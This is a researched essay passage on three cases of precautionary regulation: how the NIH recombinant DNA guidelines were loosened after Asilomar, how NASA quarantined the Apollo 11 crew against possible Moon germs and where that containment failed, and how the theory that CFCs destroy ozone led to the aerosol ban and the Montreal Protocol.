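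The NIH rules were less effective at controlling what researchers did in the laboratory. Every level of containment required insect control, but a Harvard biologist complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) that his building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that he believed was approved but NIH had not yet certified. His group discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria, but eventually destroyed them. Yi reports that the university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at about this time thought it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

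The guidelines did change how people worked. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. His new company, Genentech, paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead, which avoided the restrictions because they were aimed at natural DNA with unknown contents. This was partly a way round the rules, but it also removed much of the hazard that had worried Pollack, because a gene assembled from scratch cannot contain a hidden tumour virus.

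### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines required a review at least once a year, and the scientists' estimates of the hazard soon began to fall. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference* that most of the people at Asilomar probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease and epidemics needed to judge the risk. When specialists in these subjects met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they agreed almost unanimously that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic germ. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, make people ill and spread between them, and K12 already survived poorly in the gut. Some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium now thought they had exaggerated the risk.

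Biologists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature more often than they had realised, so the hybrids were less novel than they had seemed. Then they discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these out as animal cells do, so a bacterium that acquired a natural animal gene usually could not use it.

The most direct test resembled Mertz's abandoned experiment but put mice at risk instead of people. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH worked with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. It infects mice very easily and does not appear to infect humans. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, and put these into weakened K12. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this, so they used one at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They fed the bacteria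 to some mice and injected them into others, and later tested the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies, which would reveal an infection even in a mouse that seemed healthy.

Live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect any mice. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it alone, it did infect mice, so the DNA still worked but the bacteria had failed to deliver it. Injecting the bacterial virus lambda carrying two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end could also infect mice, although far less efficiently than injecting polyoma itself. Handling a virus's DNA in K12 bacteria was much safer for a scientist than handling the virus, although the experiments established this only for one virus in one kind of bacterium.

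Martin and Rowe's team published these results in March 1979, almost five years after the Berg letter asked for such tests. NIH had already loosened its guidelines in December 1978, though its officials probably knew by then how their colleagues' experiments were going. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces part of the revision to a meeting of virus experts at Ascot, England, and describes how the burden of proof shifted towards those who wanted restrictions. By 1988, when Morone and Woodhouse wrote their study, biologists had done thousands of experiments without known harm to health. Few of the constraints remained by 2015.

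Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, gives a more political explanation, drawing on the historian Susan Wright. In this account, scientists and the new biotechnology companies pushed for weaker rules once it was clear that Congress would not pass a law. Both explanations can be true, because the companies wanted looser rules regardless of the evidence, and the evidence also supported loosening them.

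### Arguments over Asilomar

Watson signed the Berg letter but later turned firmly against it. At Asilomar, he, Cohen and Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement. Later evidence supported Watson's view more than the organisers', and the precautions did delay useful research. But nobody had this evidence in 1975. The organisers were proposing modest restrictions while scientists found out whether a very bad outcome was possible, and they said at the time that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared. Watson's objection is stronger when applied to the years after 1976, when scientists were still building expensive laboratories to contain a hazard that infectious disease experts had come to doubt.

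Other critics thought the biologists were protecting themselves. The lawyers at Asilomar warned that if scientists did not agree on their own rules, federal agencies would write the rules. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Stanford also applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had signed. Yi reports that Berg knew about the patent and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions.

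Self-interest clearly played a part, and it probably helped, because the threat of legislation gave scientists who doubted the hazard a reason to accept rules anyway. It does not seem to have weakened the rules, since NIH's were stricter than those the scientists had proposed. The more serious consequence was that the people who did the research also decided which questions deserved attention.

Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons. He thought the first would raise ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, and they left him out. The participants circulated a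 letter from an activist group, Science for the People, but did not discuss it.

Biological weapons seemed to be a settled matter because governments had already signed a treaty banning them, which came into force a month after the conference. It later emerged that some states had defied the treaty, but laboratory rules could not have stopped a secret weapons programme, and Baltimore has since said that natural germs still make more promising weapons than artificial ones. The narrow agenda also made agreement possible in three and a half days, because people who disagreed about eugenics could still agree about air pressure and safety cabinets.

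Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, objects to the model of scientists governing themselves. He argues that the public may accept it for a while, but that in the long run it "has engendered reactive distrust". There was certainly distrust soon after the guidelines appeared. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a National Academy forum on the research, chanting "we will not be cloned", and a coalition of environmentalists and scientists argued that commercial interests would undermine the rules. However, Americans had recently lived through Vietnam, Watergate and revelations about unethical medical experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of this distrust Asilomar caused. Hurlbut's argument about what the biologists left out is stronger, because containment rules could not reassure people who objected to genetic engineering itself.

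### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organisers invited a wider range of people than in 1975, including many early-career researchers, and put weapons on the agenda. Some attendees had recently called for a moratorium on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

The participants spent the three months after the meeting drafting and endorsing separate appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of issuing a joint statement. They published twenty-seven, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). One condemned biological weapons. Others dealt with releasing engineered organisms into the environment and with using artificial intelligence in biology. An entreaty needed the support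 of only 10 per cent of the attendees, about thirty people, so publication does not mean that the attendees as a whole agreed with it.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that anyone could repeat the original conference. He told Michigan Public that very few people could do the experiments in 1975, and it made sense to put them in a room together. The tools are now cheap and widely available.

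## Why did NASA quarantine its astronauts against Moon germs, and did the quarantine work?

In the summer of 1969, six years before the main Asilomar conference, NASA quarantined the three astronauts of Apollo 11, the first crew to land on the Moon. It wanted to prevent *back contamination*, which means bringing organisms from another world to Earth, though almost nobody believed the Moon had germs. The crew spent three weeks in isolation while technicians exposed animals and plants to lunar dust. Nothing from space had ever made anyone ill, so this was an anticipatory rule in the strong sense. There turned out to be no Moon germs, and for a long time that made the quarantine look better than it was.

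### From a fringe worry to a federal rule

The biologist Joshua Lederberg worried about contamination between worlds in the 1950s, but few people extended this concern to Moon rocks. In 1959 a NASA working group recommended that the first astronauts to land on the Moon bring some rocks back. According to Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, none of the group's scientists suggested that the rocks might be dangerous.

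The Space Science Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, raised the possibility of microbes on the Moon in 1960, noting that the cold and vacuum a little below the surface would preserve them well. In 1962 it asked NASA to quarantine both samples and astronauts. Carl Sagan warned that lunar microbes might "multiply explosively" on Earth, though he thought it extremely unlikely that harmful ones existed. When a senator asked about the danger in 1963, NASA promised to study it but did not, according to *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a NASA history of these precautions. NASA's engineers in Houston were planning a room about ten feet square for opening the sample boxes, to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth.

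In July 1964 the Board held a conference with the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture, the Army and other agencies. The participants concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that failing to find any would not prove there was none. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, records that someone in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside this conclusion. The complaint was fair, because the same argument would justify precautions against almost anything, though scientists would soon at least be able to check the Moon rocks for germs in a laboratory. The conference recommended isolating the crew for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind a biological barrier.

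NASA could ignore advice, but some of the agencies at the conference had legal powers. The Public Health Service could make and enforce regulations to keep communicable diseases out of the country, and the Department of Agriculture had similar authority over threats to crops and livestock. In September 1965 their officials met NASA's in Houston. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, argued that the lunar surface must be sterile because it had no water and was exposed to intense ultraviolet light and extreme temperatures. James Goddard, who ran the health service's Communicable Disease Center, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in sheltered places, and nobody could. NASA then asked whether immigration officers would admit an Apollo crew handled like earlier crews, who had only orbited the Earth, and the health officials said no.

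The right to enter the United States was therefore a control point. A month later a division chief in Houston told his engineers to assume that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth". He also told them not to give the usual answer that the spacecraft's weight, cost and schedule allowed no changes.

Early in 1966 NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, chaired by Goddard's successor, David Sencer. Its members came from the health service, the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. The regulators insisted on dropping the word "advisory" from its name, then spent more than eighteen months bargaining with NASA over its powers. In August 1967 they agreed not to take any action that might affect the Moon programme, such as refusing to let the astronauts into the country, unless the member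 agencies were unanimous. Because NASA was a member, this gave it a veto over its own regulators. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the safe conduct of the mission required otherwise. Carter points out that NASA could have stretched this exception to cover almost anything.

There was little public pressure for any of this. The press took an interest only in late 1968, and thousands of people wrote to NASA the next year, when Michael Crichton's novel about a germ from space, *The Andromeda Strain*, was a bestseller. By then a few scientists and two or three agencies with statutory powers had settled the policy.

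### A laboratory with two jobs

In August 1966 Congress gave NASA $8.1 million to build the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. NASA expected to spend another $7 million on equipment and $1.6 million a year on running costs. The building and its equipment came to less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Apollo's total cost of about $25 billion, and NASA would have needed some of the facility anyway to keep the Moon rocks clean.

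The laboratory had to protect the rocks from contamination by the Earth's germs and prevent any lunar germs from escaping. Technicians handled the samples inside sealed cabinets, using gloves fixed to the cabinet walls. Air pressure was lower inside the laboratory than outside, as in the later P3 laboratories. The laboratory sterilised air and liquid waste before releasing them, and used autoclaves to sterilise solid objects with steam.

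None of this worked reliably. The gloves on the vacuum chamber had to withstand full atmospheric pressure, which made them stiff and hard to use. The autoclaves filled with water. The laboratory's first manager thought quarantine was a waste of time, and he and the doctor in charge of it almost stopped speaking to each other. An inspection in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies. In a full rehearsal in March 1969, every section of the laboratory had at least one break in containment.

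On 7 April Sencer told NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without "rather drastic changes". NASA brought in new managers, and inspectors visited in late May and listed what still needed fixing, but nobody inspected the laboratory again. The head of each section signed a certificate of readiness, and the last signature came less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down. John Hodge, who had led the 1968 inspection, had suggested testing the barriers with Q fever, a disease that puts people out of action for several days. NASA objected strongly, and the committee also advised against it, because a leak might have made much of Houston ill. Both evidently doubted that the laboratory could contain the germ.

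### The argument about the hatch

The laboratory could not contain any Moon germs that escaped before reaching it, and the capsule was going to land in the Pacific. The committee therefore wanted a ship to lift the capsule out of the water unopened, with the astronauts inside, and put it straight into a sealed van.

NASA had not designed the capsule to stay sealed after landing. It needed outside air to keep the crew cool and to stop carbon dioxide from building up. Engineers considered putting a bacterial filter on the vents, but it would have cut the air flow by about 83 per cent, and a fan strong enough to compensate would have added about 470 pounds to the spacecraft. Lifting the capsule with the crew inside was also dangerous. In eight-foot swells, the load on the ship's crane might reach 44,000 pounds, well above the crane's limit of 32,000.

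Wolf Vishniac, the National Academy's representative on the committee, proposed that swimmers attach a filter and a powered fan from outside. NASA thought this too risky for the swimmers. Vishniac complained that Apollo's "irresistible progress is being used to brush aside the inconvenient restraints" of the quarantine. Sencer protested too, but accepted NASA's plan on the condition that the astronauts clean the capsule on the way home.

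The cleaning plan relied on chemical filters that were already in the capsule to remove carbon dioxide. NASA told the committee that the filters caught at least 43 per cent of the particles passing through them, and that the cabin's air passed through them 180 times a day. If those figures were right, only about 1.5 per cent of the floating dust would remain after an hour, and practically none by splashdown. But this calculation applied only to floating dust. Armstrong and Aldrin found that lunar dust clung to everything it touched, and that their improvised vacuum cleaner did not remove it very well.

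NASA had chosen to protect three men from a familiar danger, even though this exposed everyone else to a remote one. John Stonesifer, who worked on recovering the capsule, told Meltzer that NASA did not believe back contamination would happen. In 1966 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, told Congress that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million, and at a later hearing he said one in a billion. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If the organism had killed them all, the first figure implies 36 expected deaths and the second about four, both more than the three men in the capsule. This calculation is crude, because Mueller's odds were guesses, few germs could kill everybody, and a sealed capsule might have leaked anyway, but even a one-in-a-billion chance was not obviously too small to matter.

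### From splashdown to release

Apollo 11 came down on 24 July 1969, less than thirteen miles from the aircraft carrier USS Hornet. Swimmers fastened a flotation collar round the capsule, opened the hatch and passed in three isolation garments, which covered the astronauts from head to toe and filtered the air they breathed out. The swimmers wiped the vents and the hatch with iodine disinfectant. The astronauts climbed into a raft, where they and a swimmer scrubbed each other's suits with bleach. A helicopter whose crew wore oxygen masks took the astronauts to the ship, and the swimmers sank the raft.

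On the Hornet the astronauts walked into the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted Airstream trailer with filters and low air pressure inside. When they took off their garments, there was salt water inside, so the garments had probably leaked. President Nixon congratulated them through the window, while a helicopter stood by to take him away if the trailer leaked. The crew stayed in the trailer while the ship sailed to Hawaii and a cargo plane flew them to Texas, and they reached the laboratory early on 27 July. The rocks had gone ahead by air.

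The crew's 21 days of quarantine counted from their first exposure to the dust, so the earliest release date was 11 August. Doctors watched them for signs of illness, but this could reveal only a disease that produced symptoms within three weeks. In the sample laboratories, technicians exposed mice, quail, shrimp, oysters, cockroaches, algae and seedlings to lunar material, and tried to grow microbes from it. If an animal or plant suffered, the technicians would have to find out whether the cause was a poison or something that multiplied, and at least some of the samples would stay in quarantine. They found no harmful organisms, though some of the plants grew faster in the dust. The committee released the crew on 11 August, and NASA began sending samples to outside scientists a month later.

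### Degroot's findings

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, went through the archives and published a much harsher account in the journal *Isis* in 2023. He concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The Deccan Herald reports that he found the scientists at the 1964 conference had thought quarantine both necessary and futile. They expected containment to fail and hoped only to slow a microbe's escape until somebody developed a countermeasure. NASA officials knew that lunar germs were an unlikely but possibly existential threat and that their precautions would probably not contain them, but they told the public that they could protect the planet.

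The capsule vented its air on the way down, then the crew opened it at sea. In the laboratory, gloves tore and equipment leaked. A photographic technician picked up a film magazine that Armstrong had dropped on the Moon and found black dust on his hand. In the weeks after the crew's return, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to join the quarantine. NASA kept most of these failures from the public. The emergency plans also allowed staff to break isolation for a fire or a medical crisis, so an astronaut who became seriously ill with a lunar disease might have gone to an ordinary hospital. Officials had known for almost a year that the autoclaves had critical faults, according to a passage from Degroot's paper that IFLScience quotes.

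Carter, who had worked at the laboratory, wrote in 2001 that it "functioned well as a containment facility", and counted only two breaches and six quarantined staff. Degroot's count is higher, but the two historians may also be judging by different standards. When laboratory staff notice a torn glove and isolate the person wearing it, they are doing part of their job, and this might have stopped a disease that spread only by close contact. But nobody could have retrieved a microbe that had reached the Pacific. John Rummel, a former head of planetary protection at NASA, told the newspaper that "we would have been toast" if the Moon had held organisms able to breed in the ocean.

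Apollo's quarantine had legal backing, a committee of regulators and a purpose-built laboratory, all before any harm had occurred. But NASA relaxed it wherever it would have endangered the crew or delayed the landing, which President Kennedy had promised by the end of the decade. NASA was more willing to spend money on the quarantine than to accept either of those. The quarantine rules also came late in the spacecraft's development. The Space Science Board had warned NASA in 1960, and Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have seen the need for the laboratory in 1961, not 1964. By the time the health service demanded a sealed capsule, the engineers were unwilling to change their design, which could not stay sealed with people in it.

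Christopher Kraft, a senior NASA flight director, thought the danger was imaginary and later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". Jordan Bimm, a historian of science, calls it "security theatre" because he thinks it gave no real protection. Both would probably agree that NASA did it for the sake of appearances.

### What NASA dropped and what survived

The committee relaxed the rules as tests kept finding the samples harmless, and the NIH loosened its guidelines for the same reason. The Apollo 12 crew wore ordinary flight suits and respirators on the way to the trailer, and after Apollo 14, in early 1971, returning crews no longer had to quarantine.

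Apollo 12 brought back a camera from Surveyor III, a robotic probe that had landed on the Moon in 1967, and technicians found living bacteria inside it, of a species common in the human throat. Scientists at the time thought someone had breathed on the camera before launch and the bacteria had survived on the Moon. But the bacteria may have come from the laboratory's own staff, which would be further evidence that its barriers were unreliable.

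International rules against contamination outlasted Apollo. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter, and to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. It leaves each state to decide what measures are necessary. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, fills in the detail with guidelines that are not binding in themselves but that the major space agencies generally follow. They sort missions into five categories:

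| Category | Missions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies of no direct interest for the origin of life | None |
| II | To bodies of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as the Moon | Mostly documentation |
| III | Flying past or orbiting worlds that might support life, such as Mars | Limits on accidental impact and contamination |
| IV | Landing on such worlds | Strict limits on microbes aboard |
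| V | Returning to Earth from anywhere beyond it | Depends on where the samples come from |

Category V has two parts. Samples from the Moon now count as "unrestricted", so they need no quarantine. Samples from Mars are "restricted", so they must stay sealed until scientists have sterilised them or shown them to be safe. The mission must also break the chain of contact, so that nothing that has touched Mars reaches the Earth outside a sealed container. Apollo could not meet this requirement, but it is much easier to meet with a robotic capsule because there is no crew that needs air.

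Life is more plausible on Mars than on the Moon, though many of the people looking for it do not expect to find anything alive. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023) quotes one of them, Hays, who thinks something may have lived there when Mars was more like the early Earth but doubts that anything does now. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to fetch the rock samples that the Perseverance rover has been collecting and open them in a high-containment laboratory. The estimated cost rose as high as $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028 and return samples around 2031, so it may be the first country to apply the restricted rules to samples from Mars.

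Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a biologist who studies invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon. According to EarthSky, scientists would keep samples there until they knew whether they were dangerous. A torn glove there would not expose the Earth straight away. But unless robots did all the work, the staff would eventually have to come home, and NASA would again have to decide when to open the hatch.

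## How did a theory about spray cans lead to a treaty on the ozone layer?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The chemist Thomas Midgley developed them for refrigerators in 1928, because existing coolants were poisonous or flammable. At a demonstration in 1930, he inhaled CFC vapour and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were using CFCs to cool food and offices, make foam, and push hairspray and deodorant out of spray cans.

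In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs, the apparently harmless gases in spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Unlike the Moon germs, this hazard was real, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later, before anyone had detected such damage. The 1987 treaty is harder to classify as a rule that came before disaster, because by then scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

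### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), and most of it is in the stratosphere, about 15 to 30 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light makes it by splitting ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions also break ozone down, so the total stays fairly steady.

Near the ground, almost nothing destroys CFCs. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. Reactions that begin by pulling off a hydrogen atom remove many other gases from the air, but CFCs have no hydrogen. Ultraviolet light of short enough wavelength would break them apart, but the oxygen and ozone overhead absorb it. CFCs from spray cans therefore last for decades and spread around the world.

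Some of it eventually rises above most of the ozone, where the strong ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom pulls that atom away from the chlorine, and the two form ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is unchanged and can start again. It stops only when it reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a more stable compound that can sink into the lower air and wash out in rain.

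By then a single chlorine atom may have destroyed roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. At that rate, the chlorine in a can holding 100 grams of the common refrigerant CFC-12 could destroy almost eight tonnes of ozone. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer would thin but not disappear.

### A ban based on theory

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and found roughly as much as industry had ever released. He wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the CFCs would end up, and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, took on the question. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974 and called publicly for an end to CFC spray cans that September.

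Spray cans were an easy target because they accounted for roughly half of American CFC use and worried customers could buy alternatives such as roll-on deodorant. Demand for CFC aerosols in the United States fell by more than half before any federal rule took effect. Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and Oregon passed a ban the same year. The industry replied that the theory was unproven, which was true, since nobody had yet detected any ozone loss from CFCs.

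In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the theory was probably right. It estimated that continuing to release CFCs at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a possible range of 2 to 20 per cent. It advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements before regulating. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration announced within weeks that they would phase out CFC aerosols anyway.

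Congress then lowered the standard of proof. The Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977 required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The agency did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, or even that the ozone had thinned. By contrast, the Supreme Court's demand for proof of a significant risk helped delay the benzene limit until 1987.

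The two agencies issued the aerosol ban in March 1978 under older laws about toxic substances, food and drugs. It ended nearly all use of CFCs as propellants from late 1978, with exceptions for essential products such as some medical inhalers. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, but most countries did not. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the United States used almost half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. Its ban therefore made a real difference to global emissions.

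Given the evidence available in 1978, this rule was anticipatory in the strong sense. It was also limited, because it did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or industrial solvents.

### The stalled years

In October 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later. His first appointees at the agency wanted fewer regulations and doubted the science, and they did not adopt the proposal.

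The science had also become less alarming. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Someone who had opposed regulation in 1980 could reasonably have felt vindicated. Meanwhile, uses the ban didn't cover kept growing, and by the middle of the decade world production was back near its 1974 level.

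Many Americans seem to have thought that the spray can ban had solved the problem. The ban had removed the part of the problem they could see in their bathrooms, and with it much of the pressure on politicians.

In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used the 1977 wording to sue the EPA for failing to act on a danger that the agency had itself reasonably anticipated. The settlement set a 1987 deadline for the agency to decide whether to regulate further. American companies therefore had to expect new rules at home whatever other countries did. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, gives this as one reason they came to support an international agreement that would bind their competitors too.

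### Vienna and the hole

Governments had been discussing a treaty since 1981, and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It set no limits on CFCs, partly because the European Community opposed the American proposals. The signatories promised to take "appropriate" measures, cooperate on research and share information. They also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would set limits, and to finish it by 1987 if possible.

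DeSombre argues that the convention, though vague, let official talks begin while governments still disagreed about the science and about whether to act at all. If they had waited until they were ready to accept cuts, they would have started later and achieved less.

Two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, a research station where their colleagues had recorded ozone since the 1950s. Ozone levels over the station each October, in the southern spring, were now about a third lower than in the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but the data-processing software had marked them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists had not yet published them.

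Nobody had predicted this. Models at the time showed a loss of a few per cent over many decades, mostly at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. The Antarctic loss was ten times as large and had developed in about a decade. It was also in the lower stratosphere, where the second of the two reactions hardly happens because there are few loose oxygen atoms.

The explanation involves clouds that form in the stratosphere over Antarctica each winter, when a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. Stable compounds containing chlorine react on the surface of the cloud particles and form compounds that sunlight splits easily. When the sun returns in spring, it releases a great deal of chlorine at once. Pairs of ClO molecules then combine, and sunlight breaks them up and frees the chlorine again without loose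 oxygen atoms.

In 1985 this was still unknown. Farman and his colleagues blamed CFCs, but other scientists suggested that air movements had carried the ozone away or that solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed it. Susan Solomon of NOAA proposed the reactions on clouds in 1986 and led an expedition to Antarctica that found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine. The strongest evidence came in August and September 1987, when NASA flew aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose sharply.

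### The Montreal Protocol

By then the diplomats had almost finished negotiating. In the spring of 1987 some of Reagan's officials tried to weaken the American position, and newspapers reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, wanted people to rely on hats and sunglasses instead. Hodel disputed the reports, but the ridicule was damaging. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to seek a prompt freeze on CFCs, a cut of at least half, and eventually their virtual elimination.

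Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by a fifth by the mid-1990s and halve it by 1999. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay the controls by ten years. Members could not buy the chemicals from non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join.

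NASA announced the results of its flights two weeks after the signing. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously on 14 March 1988. The next day, a large international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes and concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

Halving CFC use would not have been enough. The chemicals last so long that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising for decades under the 1987 schedule. But the Protocol required its members to review the controls regularly in the light of new evidence, and they soon tightened them:

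| Meeting | CFC limit for industrialised countries | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1999 | Five CFCs and the main halons |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Other CFCs, two industrial solvents, and a fund to help developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | No change | Licences for trade, to reduce smuggling |
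| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs, which spare the ozone but warm the climate |

Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment, which DeSombre thinks has received far too little attention. An adjustment needs a two-thirds majority, which since the London changes must include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. Six months after formal notice, it binds every member without further ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Most of the dramatic tightening of the schedule came through adjustments.

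The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA also provided for regular review, but the biologists started with strict rules and relaxed them as the hazard came to look smaller. The diplomats did the reverse, tightening lenient rules as evidence of the hazard grew. Reluctant governments probably found it easier to agree to lenient rules first, but this order could have been dangerous if the evidence had taken longer to arrive.

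### Whether the hole was the disaster

By the time the Protocol was signed in September 1987, scientists had known about the ozone hole for more than two years and had good evidence that chlorine was involved. DeSombre therefore goes a little too far in calling the Protocol a response to a problem that was "still only theoretical" and in saying that nobody had seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer. But scientists had not settled the cause of the hole, and the negotiators used models of gradual global loss that did not include it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it.

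That describes the formal talks, but the hole probably had some effect on the people taking part. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol, thirty months later, required a 50 per cent cut. The discovery of the hole was the most dramatic event in between, but CFC production was also growing again, the EPA had its court deadline, and American industry had changed sides, so nobody can say how much the hole contributed. The phase-outs agreed in 1990 and 1992 are easier to explain, because by then governments were responding to measured ozone loss with a known cause.

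The hole only partly fits the definition of a disaster. The damage was enormous and public, but it was over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and nobody could point to a person it had injured. Extra ultraviolet light causes skin cancer only after years of exposure, so the victims would never have appeared all at once. The hole gave politicians something to react to long before then, as a disaster would, but without most of the casualties. Later modelling suggests that far worse would have followed without the Protocol.

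The danger was also unusually easy to picture. Few people could have explained a catalytic reaction, but they could understand a shield that kept out harmful rays. Each 1 per cent of ozone lost lets through about 2 per cent more of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks. Americans had already heard in 1971 that a planned fleet of supersonic airliners might thin the ozone and cause skin cancer, and this time the threat came from spray cans in their own bathrooms.

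The word "hole" also helped, though it is misleading because the ozone layer over Antarctica never disappears completely. The lowest reading at the South Pole in 2026 was equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about one millimetre thick at ground level, compared with roughly three millimetres over most of the world.

Vividness does not fully explain the treaty, since people could picture the ozone shield and skin cancer just as easily in the early 1980s, when progress stalled. Public fear was strong enough to get rid of spray cans, but it faded as the cans disappeared.

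### The state of recovery

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Enforcement has mostly worked, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production had officially ended. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

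The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases that deplete it stay in the air for so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak in 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so a single year reveals little about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. In NOAA's announcement, Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of the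 chemicals had still been at their peak.

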